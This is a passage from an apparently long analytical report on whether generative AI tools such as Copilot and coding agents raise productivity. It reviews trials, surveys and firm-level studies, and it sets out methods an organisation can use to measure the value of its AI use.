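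The study covers one company, which didn't assign the tool at random, and GPT-3 is far weaker than current models. The study shows that even an early model could improve an outcome the company cared about.

### Email, meetings and documents

Most office work is harder to measure than the work of support agents, who do one main job with results their employer already counts. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at 66 large companies between September 2023 and October 2024. About half of the 7,137 workers got Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside programs such as Outlook, Teams and Word. Microsoft's logs recorded how people in both groups spent their time. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft.

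Workers with a Copilot licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, out of about 11.7. That average includes people who hardly touched it. For people who used it in at least half of the weeks, Dillon and colleagues estimated a saving of 3.6 hours. In essence, the calculation is

saving per regular user = saving per licence / share of workers whom a licence turned into regular users

so the two figures imply a share of about 36% (1.29 / 0.36 ≈ 3.6). The calculation assumes that occasional users saved nothing. If they saved a little, regular users saved less than 3.6 hours.

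It is less clear what people did with the time they saved. Nearly a quarter of the saving came from email outside normal working hours, which benefits workers but wouldn't raise their output. Regular users also gained about four hours a week of "concentration time", but the researchers defined this as blocks of at least 30 minutes without email, so spending less time on email increases it almost automatically. Regular users finished documents they wrote with colleagues about 25% sooner, but the total number of documents they completed didn't clearly change.

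People used Copilot most often in Teams, where it summarises meetings, but they spent as much time in meetings as before. Anyone judging Copilot by usage counts would have concluded that it helped most with meetings. The summaries may have helped people remember what was said. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people can change how they handle email on their own, but need their colleagues' agreement to change a meeting. Only about 12% of the median worker's close colleagues had a licence.

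More than 90% of workers with a licence tried Copilot, but only about 37% were using it each week by the last two months of the trial. The average worker used it in 6% of weeks at one company and 75% at another, and where someone worked predicted their use better than their industry or earlier habits did. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion paper, reports that most companies kept their highest-priority workers out of the trial because participants had only a 50% chance of getting a licence, so the results may leave out the people with the most to gain.

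### How can AI save 26 minutes a day without raising productivity?

The British government tested Microsoft 365 Copilot in late 2024 and published two reports that seem to disagree. In the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), which covered 20,000 government employees, users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver* adds that 82% would not want to go back to working without it. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) found no evidence that time savings from its 1,000 licences had improved productivity.

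Both can be true, because people can save time on a task without producing more. A saving of 26 minutes is about 6% of a working day, and it probably comes a few minutes at a time. People might use the time to read more carefully or leave on time, which wouldn't show up in a count of finished work.

The saving of 26 minutes a day is also believable, although it rests on users' own estimates. That is a little over two hours a week for all tasks, and Dillon and colleagues measured a saving of 1.3 hours a week on email alone.

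The department's negative result is weak evidence that Copilot didn't help. The department compared work done with and without Copilot in only a few observed tasks, with six people in one group and five in the other. Only 32% of participants returned the diary that provided most of the data. Six colleagues without licences told the department they hadn't noticed any improvement in the people who had them, but few people would notice if a colleague became 6% more productive.

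The department measured time more carefully. Staff recorded how long each task took with Copilot and guessed how long it would have taken without it. If they didn't use Copilot's output, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the department counted all the time spent as a loss.

Suppose someone spends 10 minutes generating a picture for a slide and guesses that drawing it would have taken an hour. A simple calculation gives a saving of 50 minutes. If the person would never have drawn the picture, the department's method gives a loss of 10 minutes. (That is too harsh if the picture improved the slide.)

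With these adjustments, most uses still saved a little time, but scheduling meetings and generating images took longer. In some tasks, people worked faster but produced lower-quality work. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reports that people made slides more than seven minutes faster on average, but the slides were worse and had to be corrected.

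### Programmers who felt faster

People can also believe that a tool is saving them time when it is slowing them down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The researchers recruited 16 developers to do 246 tasks on established projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly assigned whether the developer could use AI, which mostly meant Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

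Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI than without it. Before the trial, they expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%.

The slowdown could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. These developers also knew their code extremely well, which left AI little room to help. The most skilled support agents gained little too. The developers also chose which tasks to submit. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, described holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. Leaving out such tasks would make AI look less useful than it was.

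That problem became much worse in a second trial, which METR (2026) began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial were 18% faster with AI, with a range from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new developers were 4% faster, with a range from 15% faster to 9% slower. (*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes the first group's result as essentially unchanged. In fact it had switched from a slowdown to a speedup, which METR wrote as "-18%", a notation that is easy to misread.)

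METR thinks these estimates are probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting work that AI could do in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

An invented example shows how much missing tasks can bias a trial. A developer has eight tasks that take two hours each by hand and 5% less with AI. A ninth takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. If the developer submits only the first eight, the measured saving is 5%. Across all nine, the time falls from 36 hours to about 17, a saving of 52%. METR believes that only a minority of tasks were missing from its trial, so the real bias may be much smaller. Developers also found it hard to record their time when they worked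 on something else while an agent ran.

METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than it had a year before, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much. The 19% slowdown from early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to current tools. The gap between developers' perceived and measured speed may have outlasted the slowdown, but nobody knows. As of May 2026, METR knew of no other study that had measured both in the same people.

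### Is faster work worth more?

Even an accurate estimate of speed can exaggerate the benefit of AI, because people change what they work on. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

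Suppose a researcher used to spend 40 hours a week on important work. With AI, that work takes 30 hours, and the researcher spends the other 10 making elaborate charts. The charts would have taken 90 hours by hand but are worth only as much as four hours of the important work. The whole week's work would have taken 130 hours without AI, so the researcher is more than three times as fast. But the week's value has risen by only 10%, from 40 hours of important work to the equivalent of 44. This isn't theatre, because the researcher sincerely wanted the charts, but someone who cared about appearances could truthfully report the larger figure.

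The survey's estimates of value may be too high as well. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It found public results for two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the respondents may be unusually enthusiastic.

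### Writing code and shipping it

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked AI-assisted work through to the software that reaches users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier. They used the earlier date because, by the time of adoption, many developers who appeared not to use AI might have been using it privately.

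The table shows how much each kind of output had changed about half a year after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, and the agents in the second row work alongside the developer. A release is a version of the software packaged for people to use.

| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete, 2022 | +228% | +36% | +11% | +10% |
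| Coding agents, 2025 | +741% | +109% | +65% | +20% |

Adding agents that work on their own brings the combined gain from all these tools to about 180% for commits and 30% for releases.

The figure for commits is an average of individual percentages, which gives a lot of weight to people who rarely write code. With coding agents, the least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits, but they had been averaging less than one every two weeks. The most active quarter made 62% more, starting from about 21 a week. Weighting each group by its earlier output gives an overall increase of roughly 70%.

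Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing or testing. With the values that best fit the autocomplete results, the output of a stage is

*y* = (0.75*x*⁻³ + 0.25*h*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *x* is the output of the previous stage, *h* is human effort, and all three equal 1 before AI. When autocomplete raises lines of code by 228%, *x* becomes 3.28. If human effort stays the same, *y* is about 1.54, so developers should change 54% more files. The measured increase was 51%.

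If *x* grew without limit, *y* would still never exceed 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59. In this model, after five such stages, even unlimited code would produce only about 9% more releases. Autocomplete had already achieved roughly that, so a tool that only writes code faster could add almost nothing more. Agents can do better because they also help with later stages, and they did raise output by more than the model predicts for a tool that only writes code. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised, so the exact ceiling shouldn't be taken literally.

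The developers chose when to adopt AI, and people may pick up new tools when they are about to be busy. To check, the researchers applied the same method to two tools without AI. Subscribing to GitHub Pro, a paid account, had no lasting effect on commits, and adopting Docker, which packages software to run on different computers, was associated with a 23% increase. Busy periods therefore can't easily explain a 109% increase. The gain in releases is less certain. It was 29% among people who adopted Claude Code but close to zero among those who adopted GitHub's comparable agent or OpenAI's Codex, and different kinds of developers may have chosen each tool.

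More releases also don't mean that people use more software. Developers were adding about 100,000 apps a month to Apple's App Store by April 2026, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 between 2023 and early 2025. But the total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months didn't rise. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps are poor or whether good ones need time to find an audience. Their data also leave out most software that companies build for internal use.

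### Newer agents at Microsoft

Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied tools closer to current ones at Microsoft in early 2026. They estimated that early adopters merged 24% more pull requests than expected. Initial enthusiasm might have explained the gain, so they checked whether it faded. It was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An earlier study of Cursor in open-source projects had found a gain that disappeared by the third month.

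Engineers were much more likely to try GitHub's Copilot CLI, one of the two agents, when people around them used it. If more than a quarter of the engineers under the same senior manager had used it in the past two weeks, an engineer's odds of trying it were about three times as high as if none had. The odds were 82% higher if the engineer's own manager used it. Similar people often work together, so this doesn't prove that colleagues influenced one another. But if they did, a company could spread a useful tool without a quota, by letting people see their colleagues use it.

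Engineers who had already used Copilot in their code editor were more likely to try the new agent but less likely to keep using it, perhaps because they had a familiar tool to return to. A count of first-time users would have included those who tried the agent and then stopped.

Engineers also merged 25% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI, compared with 11% more for Claude Code. This surprised the researchers, because developers elsewhere generally preferred Claude Code. Engineers may have used the two tools for different work, so the comparison doesn't show that Copilot CLI is better. The researchers said the pressing open question was how the tools affect software quality.

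### Other people's time

Most of these measurements cover only the person using the tool. In 2025 the coaching company BetterUp and researchers at Stanford University surveyed employees about receiving "workslop", a word they popularised for AI output that looks finished but leaves the recipient to do the real work. Such a survey can show that people find workslop annoying, but it is a poor way to measure the extra time it takes to deal with. Recipients have to guess whether a colleague used AI, and how long they would have spent on the same document if a person had written it. BetterUp also sells services meant to improve how people work, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

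Programmers make similar complaints. Scientific American reports that engineers sometimes end up helping co-workers who have built incomplete software with AI, and that some open-source projects now receive more low-quality AI submissions, which take up their main developers' time. *Vibe Coding* cites Faros AI data in which review time and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than individual output.

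In a randomised trial, this extra work for colleagues can look like a benefit of the tool. Suppose Copilot saves its users an hour a week on email, but their emails become longer and take colleagues without Copilot an extra 15 minutes a week to read. The trial would show a difference of an hour and a quarter between the two groups, overstating the saving because the tool had slowed other people's work. This probably had little effect on Dillon and colleagues' results, since few people at each company had licences. The risk is smaller in the customer-support study, because a confusing reply would have left the customer's problem unsolved.

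### Why do some trials find gains and others none?

Part of the answer is what the researchers measured. The table lists the main result of each trial or rollout.

| Source | Tool | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | GPT-3 assistant | Problems solved per hour | +15% |
| Dillon and colleagues | Copilot, 2023–24 | Weekly hours on email | −1.3 |
| Dillon and colleagues | Copilot, 2023–24 | Documents completed | No clear change |
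| Government Digital Service | Copilot, late 2024 | Users' estimates of time saved | 26 minutes a day |
| Department for Business and Trade | Copilot, late 2024 | Staff accounts of productivity | No evidence of a gain |
| Becker and colleagues | Early-2025 tools | Time per task | +19% |
| METR | Tools from August 2025 | Time per task | −4% and −18%, probably understating the gain |
| Demirer and colleagues | Coding agents, 2025 | Software releases | +20% |
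| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Command-line agents, 2026 | Merged pull requests | +24% |

Better tools explain some of the differences too. Demirer and colleagues followed a group of developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. Its effect on their commits settled over several months, then rose sharply when Anthropic released a better model, Claude Opus 4.5. The developers had been practising all along, so the timing suggests that the later gain came mostly from the model. The trials of 2023 and 2024 therefore probably understate what AI can do now, though a better model alone wouldn't change habits that colleagues share, such as how long their meetings last.

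The effect of skill is less consistent. AI helped the weakest support staff most, perhaps because it passed on what the best staff already knew. Experienced programmers in 2025 had little to learn from it about their own code. But an AI agent that can take over a whole task may be most useful to someone who knows which tasks to give it and can spot its mistakes. Some senior engineers at Microsoft described using agents this way, handing over coding while they reviewed designs or sat in meetings.

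The jobs also differ in what happens to the saved time. When a support agent finishes a chat early, another customer is usually waiting, so the agent solves more problems without anyone having to plan for it. An office worker who finishes email early has no such queue and must find something else worth doing. Programmers usually have plenty of work waiting, but the code they finish sooner has to wait for a reviewer.

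## Do the gains show up in firms and in the economy?

A tool can save people time without changing anything in their firm's accounts. Part of the reason is simple arithmetic:

time saved = share of the week spent on a task × reduction in the time it takes

If AI cuts the time a person spends on certain tasks by 20%, and those tasks fill 15% of their week, it saves 0.15 × 0.20 = 3% of their time, or 1.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Even if AI did those tasks instantly, it would save only 15%. An agent that takes over more of the job can therefore save more time than an assistant that only speeds up the same few tasks.

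Some of the 3% can then disappear. The losses in this table are invented.

| | Hours a week | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Saved on the tasks themselves | 1.2 | 3% |
| Left after 18 minutes spent checking AI output | 0.9 | 2.25% |
| Left if a third of that goes on breaks or slower work | 0.6 | 1.5% |
| Average for all staff, if half of them use the tool | 0.3 | 0.75% |

The remaining time may still not raise sales. If the next stage of the work is a bottleneck, people who finish sooner only lengthen the queue, as happened with code review at the firms Chen and Stratton studied. If people use the time to write clearer reports, the improvement won't show up in the accounts unless customers buy more or pay more. And if every firm in an industry gets faster, competition may push prices down, so customers get the benefit.

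A firm's sales per employee can easily change by several per cent in a year for reasons unrelated to AI, so nobody would notice a 0.75% gain. A modestly useful tool and automation theatre would therefore both produce flat results.

### Danish workers' pay and hours

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect early, including software developers, teachers, accountants and office clerks.

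About 43% of the workers had an employer that encouraged them to use chatbots. Use was much higher among these workers than among similar workers whose employers did nothing.

| What the employer did | Had used a chatbot for work | Used one daily |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% | 7% |
| Encouraged use | 76% | 18% |
| Encouraged use, and provided a chatbot and training | 93% | 28% |

Workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use also reported greater benefits. Among people who had used a chatbot, about 79% of those who received only encouragement said it saved them time, compared with 70% of those whose employers did nothing. The encouraged users were also more likely to report better and more creative work. This is a little surprising, because encouragement should bring in people who have less to gain from the tool and so lower the average benefit. Users who received training without encouragement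 were less likely to report saving time, perhaps because employers offered the training mainly to prevent misuse.

Employers may have encouraged chatbots where they were most useful, and staff may have given the answers their managers would like. The pattern still held when the researchers adjusted for the firm's characteristics and workers' detailed tasks. But encouragement in this study means a stated policy, so the result doesn't show that a quota would work as well.

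People who had been encouraged to use chatbots and did so earned about 9% more than similar people who had neither used a chatbot nor been encouraged to, but they had already been earning more before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. When Humlum and Vestergaard compared how each group's pay changed after that date, they found no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out an average effect of more than 2%. They found no effect even among people who used chatbots daily or said they saved more than an hour a day. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots didn't grow or shrink relative to others either.

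This is strong evidence that chatbots had barely changed pay or hours in these jobs by the end of 2024. It is much weaker evidence about output, because the researchers had no company accounts after 2022. If a clerk on a fixed salary gets through 5% more work, their pay and hours stay the same, at least until the next pay negotiation, and the employer keeps the gain.

Most users (85%) said they had put saved time into other work tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks. Some of that other work existed only because of AI. About 8% of users whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, and the share was roughly twice as high where employers promoted chatbots. About 35% of these new tasks involved checking AI output or making sure AI use followed the rules.

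The extra work also reached people who didn't use AI at work. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot for their job reported new tasks because of chatbots, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of AI.

### What do executives report?

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 69% of the firms were using AI, which included robotics and older kinds of machine learning as well as chatbots. Yet 89% of executives said AI had had no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90% said it had had no effect on employment. On average, executives reported that AI had raised productivity by 0.29%.

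The 89% includes firms that don't use AI. If none of those reported an effect, about 16% of the firms that do use it reported one (11 / 69). The average may also be too low. Executives chose between no effect, an effect below 5% and an effect above 5%, and the researchers counted these as 0%, 2.5% and 7.5%. An executive whose firm had gained 0.5% would probably have chosen "no effect". If every AI-using firm that reported no effect had gained 0.5%, the average across all firms would double to about 0.6%, which is still small.

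Light use probably explains much of this. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and US employees in a parallel survey averaged about 1.8 hours. Even if each hour of use saved another hour of work, those employees would save only 4.5% of a 40-hour week, before subtracting any of the losses in the table.

The executives had little reason to flatter their firms, since they weren't paid to answer and central banks ran most of the surveys. On earnings calls, where investors are listening, firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity improvements, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026). Those mentions could be theatre, but the firms that hold such calls are usually large, and some may have had real gains by the summer of 2026. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) reports that managers' optimism about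 AI had no measurable link to productivity, which is a reason not to treat confident remarks as evidence of results.

AI improved a great deal during 2026, so the survey may already understate the gains. But reports from the autumn suggest that many firms were still struggling. Executives told Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, that most companies hadn't yet worked out what to do after giving staff access to AI. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) quotes the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who wrote in October that AI had brought "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside technology. "Zero" is too strong, since you can't tell a small gain from none in company accounts.

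### Do 95% of AI pilots fail?

The 95% figure mentioned earlier comes from MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025), which reported that 95% of organisations were "getting zero return" from generative AI. According to Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025), investors took this as evidence against AI as a whole and sold shares, although the research had not found exactly that.

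The project drew on 150 interviews with leaders, a survey of 350 employees and 300 publicly known uses of AI, according to an article excerpted in beSpacific's *MIT report*. It is hard to tell how these sources produced the 95%, partly because the standard for success kept changing. The excerpt describes the successful 5% as pilots that achieved "rapid revenue acceleration", while a passage quoted in Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) describes them as "extracting millions in value". A $50,000 tool that saved a company $300,000 a year would fail both tests.

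According to Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025), the closest the NANDA project came to calculating its 95% failure rate was a chart of how many AI tools built for a specific task got from pilot to production. About 20% of organisations had piloted such a tool, and 5% had put one into production. The 95% figure therefore counts the 80% of organisations that never ran a pilot as failures. On these figures, a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded. The failure rate among them was at most 75%, because some of the other pilots may still have been under way.

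Reaching production is also different from making money. A company can put a useless tool into production, and a pilot with no measured effect may have affected profit too little to measure. Futuriom quotes the academic Kevin Werbach, who wrote that the project should release its full data or retract the report.

It may still be true that most companies saw no financial return from generative AI in 2025. The survey by Yotzov and colleagues is much better evidence for that, because a large sample of firms answered a clear question about their results rather than about whether a pilot had survived.

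### Why did a European study find a gain?

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) estimated that adopting AI raised firms' labour productivity by 4% without reducing employment. The researchers, from the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank, used surveys and accounts from 2019 to 2024 for more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States.

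Firms that used AI had about 16% higher turnover per employee than other firms of similar size and age in the same country and industry. Adjusting for differences in assets, profits, debt and investment shrank the gap to about 3%, so most of it had little to do with AI.

Even the 3% might exist because productive firms choose to adopt AI. To deal with this, Aldasoro and colleagues matched each European firm with five American firms of similar size in the same sector. They counted the European firm as an adopter if most of its American matches were, whether or not it used AI itself. An American firm's decision to adopt AI can't depend on how well a particular European firm is doing. This method gave the estimate of 4%, with a plausible range from under 1% to about 8%.

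However, some of the 4% could be the effect of good management rather than AI. The researchers chose each firm's match by its investment per employee, whether it had issued shares or bonds, whether it innovated, and whether it formally monitored its own performance. When two European firms of the same size and sector get different matches, it is mostly because they differ in these ways. Firms that innovate and monitor their performance may be more productive with or without AI, and the main estimate doesn't adjust for either practice.

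The result also covers a broader and older set of technologies than chatbots. The survey asked about "big data analytics and artificial intelligence", so a retailer that used software to forecast demand in 2019 could count as an adopter. That may be one reason the estimate is so much larger than the gain executives reported.

The estimated effect was about 8% for firms with at least 250 employees and 4% for those with 50 to 249, while smaller firms showed no clear gain. The effect was also larger at firms that invested more in training, or in software and data. Spending an extra 1% of total assets on training was associated with a further gain of about 6 percentage points. Few firms would spend that much on training, but the pattern fits the idea that firms gain more from AI when they also invest in using it.

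### Is there an effect on national productivity?

AI appears to have had a small effect on US productivity growth by mid-2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). Productivity growth had picked up, but most of the rise seemed to predate generative AI. They also thought large effects were likely in the future. EIG's *Understanding AI and Productivity* tested whether growth had risen more in the American sectors that adopted more AI, and found mixed results.

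A small effect isn't surprising if most firms use AI lightly or not at all. US Census Bureau figures, cited by Yotzov and colleagues, show that 18% of American businesses used AI in December 2025, up from about 5% in February 2024. In the executives' survey, at almost the same time, the figure for American firms was 78%. Such gaps probably come from differences in wording, in the mix of firms and in who answers. A count of businesses also gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. In February 2024, the businesses that used AI were 5% of the total but employed 9% of the workers. Accurate figures can therefore be cited to show either that AI is everywhere or that it is still rare.

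Some economists forecast AI's effect on the whole economy by multiplying the share of work it will affect by the average saving on that work. Daron Acemoglu used this method to estimate that AI would raise US productivity by at most 0.66% in total over ten years. Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani estimated a gain of 1.5 percentage points a year, or about 16% over a decade. The two forecasts use different measures of productivity, but that can't explain most of the gap. Such forecasts depend on guesses about which tasks AI will be able to do. Agents now do long pieces of work that earlier models couldn't, so the lowest forecasts look less plausible than they did.

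### The argument for a delay

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American productivity growth rose in the mid-1990s, and many economists attribute much of the rise to computers.

The economic historian Paul David compared computers with electric motors in 1990. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts. At first, many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts, so they gained little. The larger gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order the work required, put up lighter buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Power stations had been selling electricity since the 1880s, but manufacturing productivity didn't surge until the 1920s.

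Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described a general version of this pattern, the productivity J-curve, in 2021. A new technology requires a firm to redesign its work and train its people, which is an investment, but accounts mostly don't record it as one. Suppose 100 people each produce one unit a day, and five of them spend a year redesigning the work. Output falls to 95, so measured productivity drops by 5%, even though those five are making something valuable. The next year they return to their usual jobs, and the new process raises output to 108. On a graph, productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

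In that example, the dip comes from what the accounts leave out, but McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that factories also suffered real losses. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* uses Census Bureau data on American manufacturing for 2017 and 2021, and reports that productivity fell at first when factories adopted AI. Factories also built up stocks of half-finished goods, bought robots and cut jobs. McElheran told MIT Sloan that "AI isn't plug-and-play" and that the changes it requires cause friction, particularly at established firms.

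Early adopters that got through the initial losses later grew faster on average, but total output can fall even when the survivors grow. Suppose ten factories each produce 100 units, two close after adopting AI, and the other eight grow to 120. The survivors have grown by 20%, but total output has fallen from 1,000 to 960. A firm deciding whether to adopt can't know whether it will survive the losses.

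AI was also still uncommon in factories at the time. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that in a compulsory survey of about 28,500 plants, only 22.8% reported any use in 2021. That was before ChatGPT, so both papers are about AI that firms built into production rather than chatbots used alongside it.

### Is it a delay or theatre?

If the five people in the J-curve example had spent the year sending pointless queries, output would also have been 95. Heavy use with flat results could therefore mean either delayed gains or theatre, and telling them apart requires other evidence.

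One sign to look for is whether a company is changing how it works. The factories that adopted AI were visibly disrupted. A company that adds a chat assistant to its old way of working has no such disruption, so it has little reason to expect the kind of later gains David described. However, a dip in output doesn't prove investment, since a bad tool would cause one too.

The Danish survey has some evidence of investment. About 26% of the new AI-related tasks involved fitting AI into existing work, such as tuning a coding assistant with examples from a project. But that category also includes writing policies on AI use, which could be useful preparation or the kind of ceremony that Meyer and Rowan described.

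Gains should also appear in individual teams and workplaces long before they appear in national statistics. A well-designed electric factory could outproduce its neighbours while most of the country still ran on steam. The customer-support agents described earlier solved more problems per hour while national figures showed no gain. If a company has used AI heavily for two years and can't point to one team with better results, delay becomes a less convincing explanation for the missing gains.

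People who argue that the gains are delayed also need to state when they expect them, because otherwise no number of disappointing years could count against the argument. Electricity and computers are examples chosen with hindsight. Total quality management was also widespread, but the large companies that adopted it showed no gain in profitability three to five years later.

The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI, on average, to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, a forecast that can be checked. They have been fairly accurate in predicting their own firms' sales and staffing a year ahead, but they have had much less practice predicting the effects of AI. The researchers plan to repeat the AI questions twice a year. If use keeps rising and nearly nine in ten executives still report no effect in 2028, it will be hard to argue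 that the gains are only delayed.

Early use of AI was a worthwhile investment only if firms that started sooner get more out of the new models than similar firms that started late. If the gains do arrive, that alone won't settle the question, because better models might bring them regardless of earlier use. A firm that waited would then get the gains too, without having paid for years of licences and queries.

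## How can an organisation tell whether its AI use is worth it?

An organisation can look for gains in its own work without waiting for national statistics. The cheaper methods mostly show how people use AI. To find out whether that use is worth its cost, the organisation also needs to measure results and make a fair comparison.

| Method | Main cost | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Usage counts | Almost none | Run pointless queries and agents |
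| Delivery measures | Joining data from several systems | Split work into small, safe changes |
| Records linking AI sessions to tasks | Changing software to keep them | Accept AI output without checking it |
| Reading a sample of queries | Privacy | Make pointless queries look like work |
| Group-level telemetry | Detailed logs on large groups | Hold long sessions that change nothing |
| Rollout in random order | Delay for some staff, and a large sample | Favour the early groups |
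| Lifting a usage target in some units | Possible loss of useful queries | Keep padding in case managers still look |

### Usage counts and delivery measures

DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a Google research programme on how teams deliver software, sees some use for token counts. In its 2026 article on tokenmaxxing, DORA suggests that the heaviest users may have found methods they could teach their colleagues. Ranking individuals can prevent this sharing, and DORA had heard of developers keeping their best prompts to themselves to stay ahead. It calls individual scores "harmful" and company-wide totals "meaningless", though totals do matter for the bill. It suggests counting tokens by team, application or type of use instead. These counts can expose a runaway agent, as Shopify's cut-offs do, or help set next quarter's budget.

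To measure results, DORA recommends metrics that software teams used before AI. *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics* (Harvey) describes five. Three measure throughput: how long a finished change takes to reach users, how often the team releases changes, and how quickly it recovers from a failed release. The other two measure instability: the share of releases that need immediate repair, and the share that are unplanned responses to an incident. DORA added the last measure in 2024 to capture rework.

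Together, these measures would show whether a team was shipping more code but also breaking things more often. However, a team could improve both its release frequency and its failure rate by shipping a hundred typo fixes. Harvey warns that teams will game the measures if managers turn them into goals, and that comparing a mobile app with a mainframe system can be misleading. He also thinks connecting several systems to get precise data may not be worth the initial expense, and that a team might do better to start with a conversation.

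*The SPACE of Developer Productivity*, published by Forsgren, Storey and colleagues in 2021, presents a broader framework named after the initials of its five dimensions: developers' satisfaction, the performance of what they build, the amount of activity, communication, and the efficiency of their work. It recommends a handful of measures from at least three dimensions, including a survey. A team that already counts commits learns little by adding pull requests, because both measure activity. It would learn more by adding the time changes wait for review and asking developers how productive they feel. Combining measures also makes gaming harder when inflating one would worsen another. At the company with the doubling target, for example, a rating of review quality would have given reviewers some credit.

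An organisation needs more than one measure to tell whether its AI use is worth it. *EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026) reports that pull requests per developer at Microsoft rose by more than 20% in the first two months of compulsory remote work in 2020, while 78% of developers said they felt burned out.

Houck and colleagues also try to choose measures that do some good even when people game them, such as the time before a new employee's first pull request. They report that when one part of Microsoft gamed this measure by giving new staff trivial changes on their first day, the benefits lasted, because even fixing a typo made people set up their tools and learn how the team reviews code. A first AI query might have a similar benefit, but pasting in the same question repeatedly doesn't.

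This principle is hard to apply consistently. Microsoft also tracks pull requests per incident. Suppose AI doubles a team's pull requests from 20 to 40 a month and raises its incidents from 2 to 3. The ratio improves from 10 to about 13, although the team has 50% more incidents. Microsoft's count of "bad developer days", which includes time lost to incidents, might reflect the increase.

Even a wide set of measures leaves gaps. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) found that developers using AI also cared about their self-sufficiency and about long-term risks, which the DORA and SPACE frameworks mostly miss. If a team's results improve in the quarter after it gets an AI tool, the cause might be a reorganisation or an easier project. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) stresses having a baseline, meaning records from before the tool arrived. If the baseline is to include survey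 answers, the company has to collect them before it introduces the tool.

### What became of the AI's work?

A company can learn more by connecting each AI session to the task it was for. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) suggests recording the cost of each task given to an agent, which changes the agent made, and how often people had to correct them. The company could then see whether a $200 session fixed a fault or went towards a task that nobody finished. JetBrains had no such link, so nobody could tell what the tokens unrelated to commits had achieved.

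Young proposes recording, for each piece of work an agent does, whether the agent finished it without review, a person reviewed and accepted it, a person overrode it, the agent passed it to a person, or someone abandoned it. Which results are good depends on the system. Finishing without review is a success if the company trusts the agent to work alone, but a warning sign if people are supposed to check its work.

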